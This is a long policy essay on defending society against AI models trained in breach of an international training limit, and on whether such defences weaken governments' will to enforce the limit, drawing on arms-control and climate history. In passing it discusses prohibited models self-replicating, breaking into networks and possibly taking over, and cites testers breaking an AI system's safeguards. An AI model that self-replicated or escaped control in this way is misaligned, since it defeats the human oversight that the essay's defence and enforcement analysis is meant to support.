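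Defences could still delay a prohibited model, though they can't be relied on to stop it. Palisade's researchers expect hardened defences to stop most attempts at self-replication today. They don't expect current barriers to last, but they note that defences are improving too. A prohibited model may also start well below superintelligence and need more chips, money and time to improve itself. During that period, failed break-ins would slow it down and give people a chance to notice it.

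Hardening can hinder a model that has to gather resources from the outside world to improve. If the model improves inside the violator's own data centre, with the violator's help, the rest of the world's defences don't affect it until it leaves. Against the most capable systems, hardening mainly causes delay, which gives enforcers a second chance to act. The delay is useful only if someone is ready to use it, for example by finding the data centre or persuading the violator's government to switch it off.

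### A government that keeps the model to itself

Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate the dangers of several possible futures, including one in which the US government races to build advanced AI under its own control. In that future, they rate the danger of misuse as low, because few people would have access to the models, but the dangers of loss of control, war and lock-in as high. A government that secretly breaks a training limit would be in a similar or possibly stronger position, since its rivals would have stopped.

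A government that has the model could use it to spy. Hardened networks still help, but a government can recruit an employee when hacking fails. Since models got through even the Zero Energy network, organisations with important secrets may have to keep their most sensitive files off connected computers.

Deterrence by denial works less well against governments than against criminals, because a government often gains more from success. Suppose an attack costs 5 units to carry out, and that success is worth 20 to a criminal and 100 to a government:

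| Chance of success | Criminal's expected profit | Government's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 | 55 |
| 10% | −3 | 5 |
| 4% | −4.2 | −1 |

Hardening that lowers an attack's chance of success from 60 to 10 percent deters the criminal, but the government still attacks. The table's values are invented, and it leaves out other things a government may care about, especially exposure. If a government wants to keep the model secret, every unusually skilful attack risks revealing it. When Britain could read German messages in the Second World War, it sent reconnaissance planes to find convoys whose routes it already knew, so that the Germans would think the planes had discovered them. Good monitoring by potential victims could force a violator to be just as careful.

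Societal defence helps against some military uses of a prohibited model but not others. Separate control systems and manual switches would limit the damage from sabotage of a power grid, as in Ukraine. But if the model helps an army plan faster or design better missiles, defences such as patched hospital computers would not affect the outcome of a battle. Other countries would have to respond with their own armed forces or with diplomacy.

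Societal defence does not prevent a violator from gaining a research advantage. A government that uses the model to develop new materials, better algorithms or the next prohibited model attacks nobody, so there is no attack to detect. Other governments could spy on the programme or bargain with the violator, but neither is societal defence. If the violator gains a decisive lead, its rivals' defences against criminals will be of little help.

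The violator's own citizens may be in the most difficulty. Societal defence generally relies on the government being on the defenders' side, since it pays for stockpiles, runs the emergency teams and receives the reports of attacks. If a government uses the model to find and silence its critics, these arrangements don't protect the critics and may even help the government. Outsiders can offer encrypted communication and asylum, but it is hard to see how defence could prevent the government from locking in its power.

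### Countries that cannot pay for defence

While a training limit holds, it protects poor and rich countries equally, because the dangerous model doesn't exist. Once the limit fails, each country's protection depends on the defences it has already built or can buy.

Help with defence can come after the harm, even when the attackers are ordinary criminals. In April 2022, a ransomware group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies. Tax and customs systems went down for weeks, and in May the president declared a national emergency. The United States pledged $25 million to improve the country's cybersecurity, but only in the following year.

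COVID-19 vaccines worked and factories were producing them in large numbers, but they reached the poorest countries late. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in high-income countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that low-income countries could have averted an additional 45 percent of deaths if each had vaccinated 20 percent of its people.

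Defence in rich countries can even make things worse for poor ones. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, half of them in richer countries, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. The richer countries then harden their systems and cut that chance to 5 percent:

| Situation | Breaches in richer countries | Breaches in poorer countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country hardens | 100 | 100 | 200 |
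| Richer countries harden, attackers stay | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Richer countries harden, 800 attempts go to poorer countries | 10 | 160 | 170 |

In the last row, the world as a whole is better off, but the poorer countries suffer 60 percent more breaches than before. In reality, fewer attackers may move to them, because rich victims can pay larger ransoms. Some poor countries also have fewer systems to attack and more services that still run on paper.

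Some defences help countries that didn't pay for them. A fix for widely used software protects anyone who installs it, and a DNA supplier that screens its orders makes an attack less likely everywhere. Monitoring teams, respirators and repair crews protect only the places that have them, so rich countries that want to limit the inequality would do well to fund the shared defences first. Poor countries also don't control their access to the best defensive AI, as the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

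The agreement would not treat countries perfectly equally either. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could each block an inspection, while a small state that suspected a violation could block nothing. Despite this unequal power, the protection would be the same for everyone until somebody broke the limit.

The table below gives the likely effect of each group of measures and the strength of the evidence. "Strong" means controlled trials or large-scale data, "moderate" means realistic tests or several real cases, and "weak" means one or two cases or a simulation. "Argument only" means nobody has tested the claim.

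| Harm | Hardening computer systems | Biosecurity | Monitoring | Denying chips and removing copies | Backups and manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by criminals | Helps; moderate | Irrelevant | Helps, mostly with hosted models; moderate | Raises costs; argument only | Helps; moderate |
| Engineered epidemic | Irrelevant | Helps; strong for vaccines, weak for DNA screening | May help; weak | Raises costs; argument only | Irrelevant |
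| Model acting alone, about as capable as the best of 2026 | Helps; moderate | Helps only against a pathogen; argument only | Helps; moderate | Helps; weak | Helps; weak |
| Model acting alone, far more capable than people | May gain time; argument only | May gain time; argument only | May fail entirely; argument only | May gain time; argument only | May gain time; argument only |
| Spying or sabotage by a government | Helps but may not deter; weak | Helps only against a pathogen; argument only | Victims' own records only; weak | No effect on its own chips; argument only | Helps against sabotage; weak |
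| A government's military or research gains | Little or none; argument only | None; argument only | Little or none; argument only | Little or none; argument only | Little or none; argument only |
| Harm to countries that can't pay | Helps if others fund it; weak | Arrives late; strong for vaccines | Often missing; weak | Depends on other countries; argument only | Partly affordable; argument only |

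## Whether a defence plan weakens the incentive to enforce limits

Governments that signed a training limit would fund inspectors and intelligence and impose sanctions because a violation could harm them far more than enforcement would. Societal defence reduces some of that harm. The moral hazard worry is that governments expecting less harm from a violation will do less to prevent one, making violations more likely. A plan that doesn't work could weaken enforcement as much as one that does, if governments expect it to work.

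Nobody prominent seems to have argued that a defence plan would weaken the incentive to enforce limits on AI training, although economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s. The nearest published version is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations*, which warns that resilience in the leading AI countries gives no "blank cheque" for releasing models carelessly, because poorer countries would stay exposed. The post does not discuss how strictly governments would enforce a ban. MIRI's researchers, who have the most obvious reason to raise the worry, mostly argue that defence would fail against the worst harms.

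### A simple model of effort and loss

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of preparing for a loss without buying insurance. Self-protection, such as careful wiring to prevent a house fire, makes the loss less likely. Self-insurance, such as a sprinkler, makes the loss smaller. Enforcing a training limit is self-protection against a violation, and societal defence is self-insurance.

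Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance doesn't always make people careless. If an insurer charges careful customers less, insurance can give them a reason to take more care. A government that prepares its own defences has no insurer to offer it a discount for good enforcement.

Healthcare Economist, an economics blog, describes the basic setup, in which someone spends effort to lower the chance of a loss. For a government enforcing a training limit, a simple version is:

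total cost = x + L × e^(−x)

Here x is spending on enforcement, L is the loss from a violation in the same units, and e^(−x) is the chance of a violation, where e is about 2.718. With no enforcement a violation is certain, and each unit of spending cuts the chance by about 63 percent. The government does best when a small increase in spending would reduce the expected loss by the same amount, which happens when x is the natural logarithm of L.

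The table gives the results for a loss of 100, excluding the cost of the defence. In the last two rows, a violation causes a further loss of 100 that no defence can reduce.

| Situation | Enforcement | Chance of violation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.6 | 1% | 5.6 |
| Defence halves the loss | 3.9 | 2% | 4.9 |
| Government wrongly thinks defence halves the loss | 3.9 | 2% | 5.9 |
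| Further loss of 100, no defence | 5.3 | 0.5% | 6.3 |
| Further loss of 100, defence halves the first loss | 5.0 | 0.67% | 6.0 |

In this model, a defence plan does weaken the incentive to enforce limits. A defence that halves the loss from a violation doubles the chance of one, so the expected loss stays the same (1 percent of 100, then 2 percent of 50). The government's whole benefit is lower spending on enforcement, which leaves it better off overall if the defence costs less than about 0.7. Spending less on enforcement is a sensible choice for a government that bears all the costs itself and knows how well its defences work.

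The third row shows that a government that doesn't know its plan is worthless, and relaxes enforcement because of it, ends up worse off than if it had never had a plan. A plan can still help if it is less effective than promised. If the government thinks the plan halves the loss, it is still better off than with no plan as long as the plan really cuts the loss by at least about 15 percent.

The opposite mistake does less harm. If the defence halves the loss but the government thinks it useless, the government spends too much on enforcement and loses about 0.2, compared with about 0.3 for trusting a worthless plan. An unsure government therefore has a slight reason to err towards enforcement. Governments have good reason to be unsure, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

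When there is a further loss that defence can't reduce, enforcement falls by only 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the chance of a violation rises by a third instead of doubling. More generally, the effect depends on the share of the total loss that defence removes. Suppose that an AI takeover would cause a loss of 900 and misuse a loss of 100, and that defence halves only the loss from misuse. The total falls from 1,000 to 950, and the chance of a violation rises by only about 5 percent. So if governments shared MIRI's view of the danger, defence against misuse would hardly weaken enforcement, but governments that worried only about crime and terrorism would relax it much more.

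These numbers depend on an invented curve, and real enforcement may not shrink so smoothly. Suppose an inspectorate costs 4 and cuts the chance of a violation from 10 percent to 1 percent. Without defence, it prevents an expected loss of 9, so it is worth paying for. If defence halves the loss, the inspectorate still prevents 4.5, which is more than it costs. If defence removes 60 percent of the loss, the inspectorate prevents only 3.6, and a government that weighed only costs and losses would close it. As defence improves, moral hazard might therefore go unnoticed for years and then appear suddenly.

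### When other countries bear the risk

The model has one government, but a violation could harm countries that have no say in enforcement spending. Suppose a rich country does all the enforcing, and a poorer neighbour would also lose 100 from a violation. Without defence, the rich country's total cost is 5.6 and the neighbour's expected loss is 1, a combined 6.6. If the rich country uses defence to halve its own loss from a violation, and cuts enforcement accordingly, its total cost falls to 4.9 but the neighbour's expected loss doubles to 2. The combined total rises to 6.9, even though the defence works as intended.

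*Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies* (2008) describes a similar problem among insured people who can contaminate each other. If they can't coordinate, they invest too little in protection, because part of the benefit goes to others. Limiting their insurance cover partly corrects this. The equivalent for governments would be to deliberately leave themselves undefended, which few would accept. Governments would do better to decide on enforcement together. If the rich country counted its neighbour's loss as its own, it would spend 5.0 on enforcement, as in the last row of the table, and the two countries' combined cost would be 6.0.

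A country that expects others to send vaccines and repair crews also has less reason to police the AI companies on its own territory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, uses the term charity hazard for cases where the prospect of a bailout limits what someone can lose.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists several ways insurers discourage carelessness. They leave customers to bear part of the loss, charge more for riskier behaviour, monitor customers, and refuse cover to those who don't follow safety rules. In his account, these measures outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes for some risks and markets but not for others.

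An international fund for defence could borrow some of these tools, for example by funding only countries that open their data centres to inspectors. The fund would then reward countries for accepting enforcement. These conditions would have to apply to money for long-term projects and not to emergency supplies, because withholding vaccines from a country during an epidemic would also endanger its neighbours.

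### What defence does to the violator

A government or company that trains a prohibited model presumably wants something from it, and good defences may leave it with less to gain. The argument so far has left this out by assuming that the violator behaves the same whether or not its targets are defended. This effect is deterrence by denial, applied to the decision to train the model. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a similar effect on people who misuse a model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes a related claim, that using machine learning for cyberdefence reduces the incentive for cyberattacks and so makes conflict less likely.

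Suppose a government expects a prohibited model to bring it 30 through stolen secrets and blackmail and 20 through faster research, and expects the project to cost 40, including likely penalties. It gains 10 by going ahead. If other countries' defences halve what it can steal or extort, the model is worth 35, and the project is no longer worth doing. But if the government expected 10 from attacks and 40 from research, the model would still be worth 45 after the same defences, and it would go ahead. Defences therefore work best against violators who want the model for attacks, and do little to deter a government that wants a research or military lead.

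Denial doesn't necessarily make violations rarer, either. Suppose that defence halves the chance of a violation at every level of enforcement, as well as halving the loss. If the government in the model kept spending 3.9 on enforcement, the chance would return to 1 percent, the same as without defence. But the government minimises its total cost by cutting enforcement again, to 3.2, which brings the chance back up to 2 percent and the total cost down to 4.2. Denial makes defence better value, but it lowers the chance of a violation only if something stops the government from cutting enforcement, such as a fixed contribution to an international inspectorate.

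Defence could also make governments more willing to act against a violator, because they would have less to fear from retaliation. Some proposals depend on a willingness to use force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky wrote that countries in an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A government considering an airstrike, or a milder measure such as sabotage, would have to expect attacks on its own power grid and hospitals in return.

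Suppose that letting a forbidden run finish would cost a government 35, of which defence could reach 20, and that retaliation for stopping it would cost 40. Here defence halves every cost that it can reach:

| | Cost if the run finishes | Cost of retaliation | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without defence | 20 + 15 = 35 | 40 | Let the run finish |
| With defence | 10 + 15 = 25 | 20 | Stop the run |

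Defence makes the government more willing to enforce the limits in this example because it halves all of the harm from retaliation but only part of the harm from the model. If it halved all of both harms, the government's choice would stay the same. The example also assumes that the violator retaliates by hacking rather than with missiles, which hardened computer systems would not stop.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, doubts that such threats would work between great powers. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He instead recommends pledges not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He expects countries that feel secure to be less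 tempted to start a preventive war.

If he is right, resilience makes war less likely, but it also makes a threat to bomb a violator's data centre less believable. People who think such an attack would always be too dangerous will see this as an advantage of defence, while people who think an agreement can't survive without the threat will see it as moral hazard.

### Competing budgets

Defence could weaken enforcement in practice if the two compete for money. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to whole countries and find that badly coordinated governments can neglect prevention entirely. In their example, an island that suffers floods can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or set aside food in dry years for the next flood. Floods come every other year without dikes and every six years with six-foot dikes. To have 60 pounds of food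 ready for a flood, the island must save all 60 in the single dry year between floods if it has no dikes, but only 12 in each of five dry years if it has them.

Dikes therefore make the food reserve cheaper. But suppose separate ministries run the two programmes, and the reserve fully compensates people for floods. The dike ministry sees that people are equally well off in wet and dry years, concludes that preventing floods achieves nothing, and stops building. It overlooks how much frequent floods add to the cost of the reserve. Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard", because the government bears the losses itself.

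Governments are likely to divide the work on prohibited models in the same way, with health and cybersecurity agencies preparing defences while diplomats and intelligence services enforce the limit. The extreme result is unlikely because no defence plan would leave a country as well off after an engineered epidemic as before it. Many defences also cost the same however often anyone breaks the limit. A hospital, for example, has to patch its computers anyway. A smaller but more realistic danger is that an agency that considers only its own budget may underrate what enforcement does for the other agencies. Ihori and McGuire recommend coordinating the two functions, and a joint budget review would be a simple way to start.

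Spending on enforcement can also crowd out defence. If the chance of a violation is 10 percent, a defence that halves a loss of 100 saves 5 on average. If the ban cuts the chance to 1 percent, the same defence saves only 0.5, and a finance minister might refuse to pay 2 for it. That refusal is sensible if the 1 percent estimate is right, but if the limit is in fact easy to evade, the country will have weak enforcement and weak defences.

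Governments currently spend so little on resilience that it hardly crowds out anything else. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this reluctance to spend in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The greater risk for now is a plan that exists mostly on paper, because announcing one costs little and can still persuade people that the danger has shrunk.

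### Defence as an excuse

A politician who dislikes training limits can use a defence plan against them simply by saying that the country is prepared, and that inspections are therefore a waste of money or an insult to a trading partner.

Such a politician could cite serious work. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Mazarr considers resilience better suited to the danger than "enforced limits". *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents it as part of competing in AI, because accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from the technology. All of them argue openly, and someone who agrees with them has no reason to want a strict limit. Moral hazard arises when a government that has promised to enforce a limit uses the same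 arguments to do less than it promised.

Defence can loosen controls even when its supporters want both. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, think adaptation offers a better way than restriction alone to get the benefits of open-weight models while reducing the harm. This may well be right for a lawful model whose abilities people understand, but a government that accepted the argument too readily could allow a model's release before the defences existed.

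Some measures that people call resilience would directly hinder inspectors. Mazarr's proposals include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that an enemy couldn't destroy it in a first strike. But hidden data centres are what inspectors enforcing a training limit most need to find. An agreement that encouraged its parties to build resilience would have to exclude these measures, or a violator could present concealment as a precaution.

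Successful defence can also hide the danger from the public, because voters may never see why the limit matters if hardened networks stop a series of small attacks. Allison and Herzog observed that nuclear detection usually improves after a crisis, so a country that avoids small crises may also miss the push to improve its inspections. Governments can publish the attacks that their defences stopped, which would show the public the danger without the cruelty of leaving people unprotected.

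It is hard to say how much a defence plan would affect enforcement. A government determined not to enforce a limit can find another excuse, such as cost or sovereignty, so a defence plan would have the most influence on undecided governments.

### Preparedness as a condition for looser limits

An agreement can also deliberately tie its limits to defence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich presented in July 2026, considers a cap on training computation that rises in steps as the parties meet conditions for relaxing it. One possible condition is progress in preparedness, which Finke takes to include AI safety research and society's resilience to cyberattacks and economic upheaval.

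The agreement is meant to let the cap rise if preparedness has really reduced the danger. The prospect of a higher cap might persuade governments and companies to pay for defences that they would otherwise neglect. But the condition also rewards those who only appear prepared. Finke expects organisations with a financial stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting any condition, whatever its purpose. He also expects that some actors may try to keep the limits in place after AI development has become safe.

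He rates possible conditions on four qualities: how accurately they reflect the real risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier agreements offer a successful precedent. His ratings for three of them are:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty preserved | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
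| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |

The absence of incidents is easier to verify than preparedness, but opponents of relaxing the limits could stage incidents to keep them in place. A lack of incidents while the limits are in force would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

One of Finke's own examples suggests that "medium" may be generous for verifying preparedness. Zou and colleagues gave testers rewards for breaking through an AI system's safeguards. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours or so, but several people did so within five days when the challenge was open to everyone. This tested a system's own safeguards, but a government that approved its power grid or DNA screening after a private exercise could miss weaknesses in the same way. If the parties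 then raised the cap, they would be relying on a defence that didn't work, as in the third row of the first table.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the exact conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. Including rogue AI helps against moral hazard, because ordinary defences reduce that danger much less than they reduce misuse. A country therefore couldn't earn a higher cap just by stockpiling respirators.

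The agreement is weakest after five years, when the parties may extend it by two years or end it if they can't agree on conditions. Finke doesn't say what follows if they can't agree on that either, but he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so it would presumably lapse. If so, a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal. Developers who expected this could use the final year to prepare larger runs, a problem Finke raises about fixed time limits.

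Making the limits continue by default would remove that temptation. But it would let a single party keep them in force for good, and Finke thinks governments are more likely to cheat if an agreement leaves them too little sovereignty. A longer automatic extension, such as ten years, might be a reasonable compromise.

The parties could also make enforcement a condition for raising the cap. Inspectors would first have to show that they could detect a run above the new cap before it finished. A government that had neglected inspections to pay for its defences would not qualify, however good those defences were.

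## What arms control and climate policy show about planning for failure

Governments have often signed agreements that they expected somebody to break, and have sometimes prepared for violations. These cases can show whether such preparation helped treaties get ratified and whether governments then enforced them less.

### Iklé's question

In January 1961, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection: What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate was mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought detection was only half the problem. He wrote that even a high chance of detection won't deter a government that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After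 Detection—What?"*).

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), a RAND study, listed four possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might react politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further.

Iklé expected world opinion to do little to deter arms control violations, because the public forgets quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured government might drop them to protect other policies. Restoring the earlier situation would also deter little, because a violator who was caught would be no worse off than without an agreement, and one who wasn't caught would gain. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He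 had more hope for punishment that went beyond restoration, but only if other governments were visibly ready to accept higher military spending and a sharper arms race.

By this standard, resuming AI development after a violation is a restorative measure, so it hurts a violator only if they preferred the pause to the race. Societal defence does not directly take anything from the violator, though it can make the prohibited model less valuable.

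A small calculation shows why the response matters so much. Suppose a violator gains G if nothing happens to it. Other governments catch it with probability p, and once they have caught it they respond with probability r. The response cancels the gain and adds a penalty F. The expected profit from cheating is then

(1 − pr)G − prF

Cheating stops paying when F is larger than G(1 − pr)/(pr). For different values of p and r, that gives:

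| Chance of being caught | Chance that others respond | Penalty needed, as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 122% |
| 99% | 50% | 102% |
| 90% | 100% | 11% |

If governments respond only half the time, near-perfect inspections hardly reduce the penalty they need. A certain response makes a small penalty sufficient.

Roberts reviewed the record 40 years after Iklé's article. Governments had many more tools by then, such as inspectorates and multilateral sanctions, but he found few cases in which these tools had restored compliance without a change of regime. He also found that countries rarely help to enforce a treaty when the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's. A country that felt safe behind its defences might lose interest in the same way. These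 cases are the best historical support for the moral hazard worry, although the governments involved felt safe because they were far away.

Roberts also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A country whose troops are protected against chemical and biological weapons can intervene against a violator, and he thought neglecting this protection would embolden violators to use their weapons.

Enforcement can also be weak for reasons unrelated to defence. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. One of its four cases is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, but the Soviet government did not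 admit the violation until 1989. The United States had no national missile defence at the time, so its vulnerability did not lead to a quick resolution.

### The safeguards of 1963

Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the test-ban negotiators never agreed on how many inspections would be enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that summer therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

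The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had to advise on whether the United States should ratify it. They expected the Soviet Union to test in secret whenever it seemed reasonably safe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* therefore made it a condition that successful cheating would do no serious harm to the military balance. The chiefs decided that the treaty met this condition as long as the government adopted four safeguards:

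- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

They had concerns about the treaty itself, but their most serious reservation was a form of moral hazard. They feared "a euphoria in the West" that would make the public less vigilant and less willing to pay for defence. The safeguards were meant partly to prevent this.

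The safeguards probably helped the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty win ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy promised them to Senate leaders in a letter of 10 September 1963, which was instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. That was 14 more votes than it needed, so it might have passed without the safeguards, though by a smaller margin.

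There is little sign that the safeguards weakened enforcement. The fourth safeguard was itself an enforcement measure, and a week after the treaty entered into force the United States launched its first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space. When enforcement was weak, it seems to have been because little was at stake. In January 1965, fallout from a Soviet underground explosion reached Japan, an apparent breach of the treaty. The United States complained but did not pursue the matter.

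The first safeguard had a drawback, however. EBSCO notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. The American government had won support for the treaty partly by promising to work harder on everything it still allowed.

Readiness can decline while a treaty holds, as it did with the third safeguard, the ability to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. President Ford reduced it in 1976 to a "basic capability", partly because it was expensive, and in 1993 Congress banned any spending on it. The cuts did no harm, because by then hardly anyone wanted to test in the atmosphere. But a government that let its stockpile of respirators run down after 13 quiet years might not have enough when it needed them.

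The same approach failed when President Clinton tried it with a ban on all nuclear tests. He offered six safeguards, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the Senate that they supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. The Congressional Research Service expected safeguards to matter most to undecided senators. Opponents thought the government had neglected the earlier safeguards and would neglect these too.

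Only part of this carries over to AI. Three of the four safeguards kept the United States able to build and test weapons. The closest equivalent for a training limit would be to keep large clusters and staff ready for a run above the cap, which would shorten every party's breakout time. Societal defence does not shorten breakout time. The fourth safeguard, better detection, carries over directly, since a government can include it in its preparations for a violation.

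### Helping the victims of a violation

Two conventions promise help to countries that suffer from a violation. Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, commits members to assist any member that asks, "if the Security Council decides" that a violation has put it in danger. *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* (2018), published on the disarmament website The Trench, calls the article one of the convention's more obscure provisions. Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, provides for assistance without requiring a Security Council decision.

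| | BWC Article VII | CWC Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for help | The Security Council finds that a violation has endangered the country | The country considers itself attacked or threatened |
| Who decides | The Security Council, where any of five states can veto | The executive council of the convention's own organisation, by simple majority |
| Time allowed | No deadline | About six days, unless the investigation is extended |

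The six days consist of 24 hours to start an investigation, 72 to complete it, 24 for the council to meet and 24 for it to decide. The head of the organisation can send emergency help sooner if there is enough proof that there are victims.

Britain first proposed the BWC's assistance provision in 1969. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the British at first strictly separated helping the victim from confronting the aggressor, but weakened this separation that August by adding a reference to self-defence. The provision later moved into a disarmament-focused treaty, and an accompanying resolution that would have set out the UN's role disappeared. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) reports that governments have generally understood the provision to mean humanitarian rather than military help.

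The promise of help was also meant to discourage attacks. UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that international help should make biological weapons less useful, which is deterrence by denial. No state has invoked the article, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. The victims were Soviet citizens, and a government hiding its own violation was never going to ask for help.

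Article VII is not to blame for the lack of enforcement. The BWC has no formal system for verifying compliance, as NTI notes, and governments have hardly thought about the article, so it can't have made them complacent. Other defensive work did hinder enforcement, however. Daley lists biodefence among the disputes that helped to sink negotiations on inspections, along with commercial secrets and export controls. Governments may work on defences against biological weapons, but Roberts points out that the line between permitted and prohibited work is unclear, which makes it harder to judge what inspectors find. A training limit would face the same problem if governments could train powerful models in secret for defensive purposes.

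The CWC's promise of help, in Article X, made the convention harder to ratify in the United States. Opponents in the Senate claimed that it would oblige the United States to share technology that could help hostile countries with their own chemical weapons. They proposed requiring the president to certify, before ratification, that the convention's members had agreed to remove Article X. A speaker quoted in the Congressional Record called this condition "a killer" because a single member could veto the change. The Senate dropped it and approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 other conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

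One of the conditions that reassured doubters limited American payments and assistance under the convention. Another led to regular reports on the country's own defences, such as the White House's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Defense* (1998). Sceptical senators evidently worried less about defence making the country careless than about paying for other countries' defence. An international fund against prohibited models would meet the same objection, particularly if it paid for AI tools that could also be used for attack.

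The CWC has had much stronger enforcement than the BWC, including inspections and verified destruction of declared stockpiles. Its worst failure was in Syria, where the government kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that identified who was responsible for the attacks. In 2021 member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia was protecting an ally, and I know of no evidence that Article X influenced the veto.

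### Missile defence

The argument over missile defence most resembles the one about a defence plan for AI, because people disagreed about whether protection against cheating would destroy the agreement it was meant to protect. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that each superpower would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. If a country relies on being able to land 100 warheads on a rival after a surprise attack, and the rival builds a shield that stops half of them, the country needs 200 surviving warheads to keep the same deterrent. The 1972 treaty, which the Krasnoyarsk radar later violated, limited such shields for this reason.

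In October 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik and discussed abolishing ballistic missiles. Reagan wanted to keep developing a missile shield in case somebody cheated, and compared it to keeping gas masks after countries had banned poison gas. Gorbachev insisted on confining the work to laboratories for ten years, and they left without an agreement. They signed a treaty on medium-range missiles the next year, after Gorbachev had stopped making it depend on limits to the shield.

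Iklé favoured missile defences (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), which arms controllers usually opposed. Wohlstetter (1974) disputed that one side's weapons automatically provoke the other's. Both camps could cite later events. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in June 2002, and Russia renounced another arms treaty, START II, the next day. Russia later developed missiles designed to get past American defences, which Vladimir Putin blamed on the withdrawal. But the two countries kept reducing their deployed arsenals for years, and in 2010 they agreed to a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads each.

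Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on what a government defends. A missile shield alarms a rival because it could let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, but respirators and sewage tests don't do that. Hardened data centres might alarm a rival if countries were deterring each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and a power grid that withstands cyberattack gives some protection to a government planning a cyberattack of its own. Sharing defences would reduce the alarm. Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's offer to share his shield, but a software patch is much easier to share.

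### Adaptation in climate policy

Climate policy separates mitigation (cutting emissions) from adaptation (preparing for the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls). Some campaigners long avoided talking about adaptation because they feared this would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a kind of laziness.

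The economists Hassan Benchekroun, Walid Marrouch and Amrita Ray Chaudhuri found that better adaptation can reduce a country's temptation to stay out of a climate treaty and benefit from other countries' emissions cuts.

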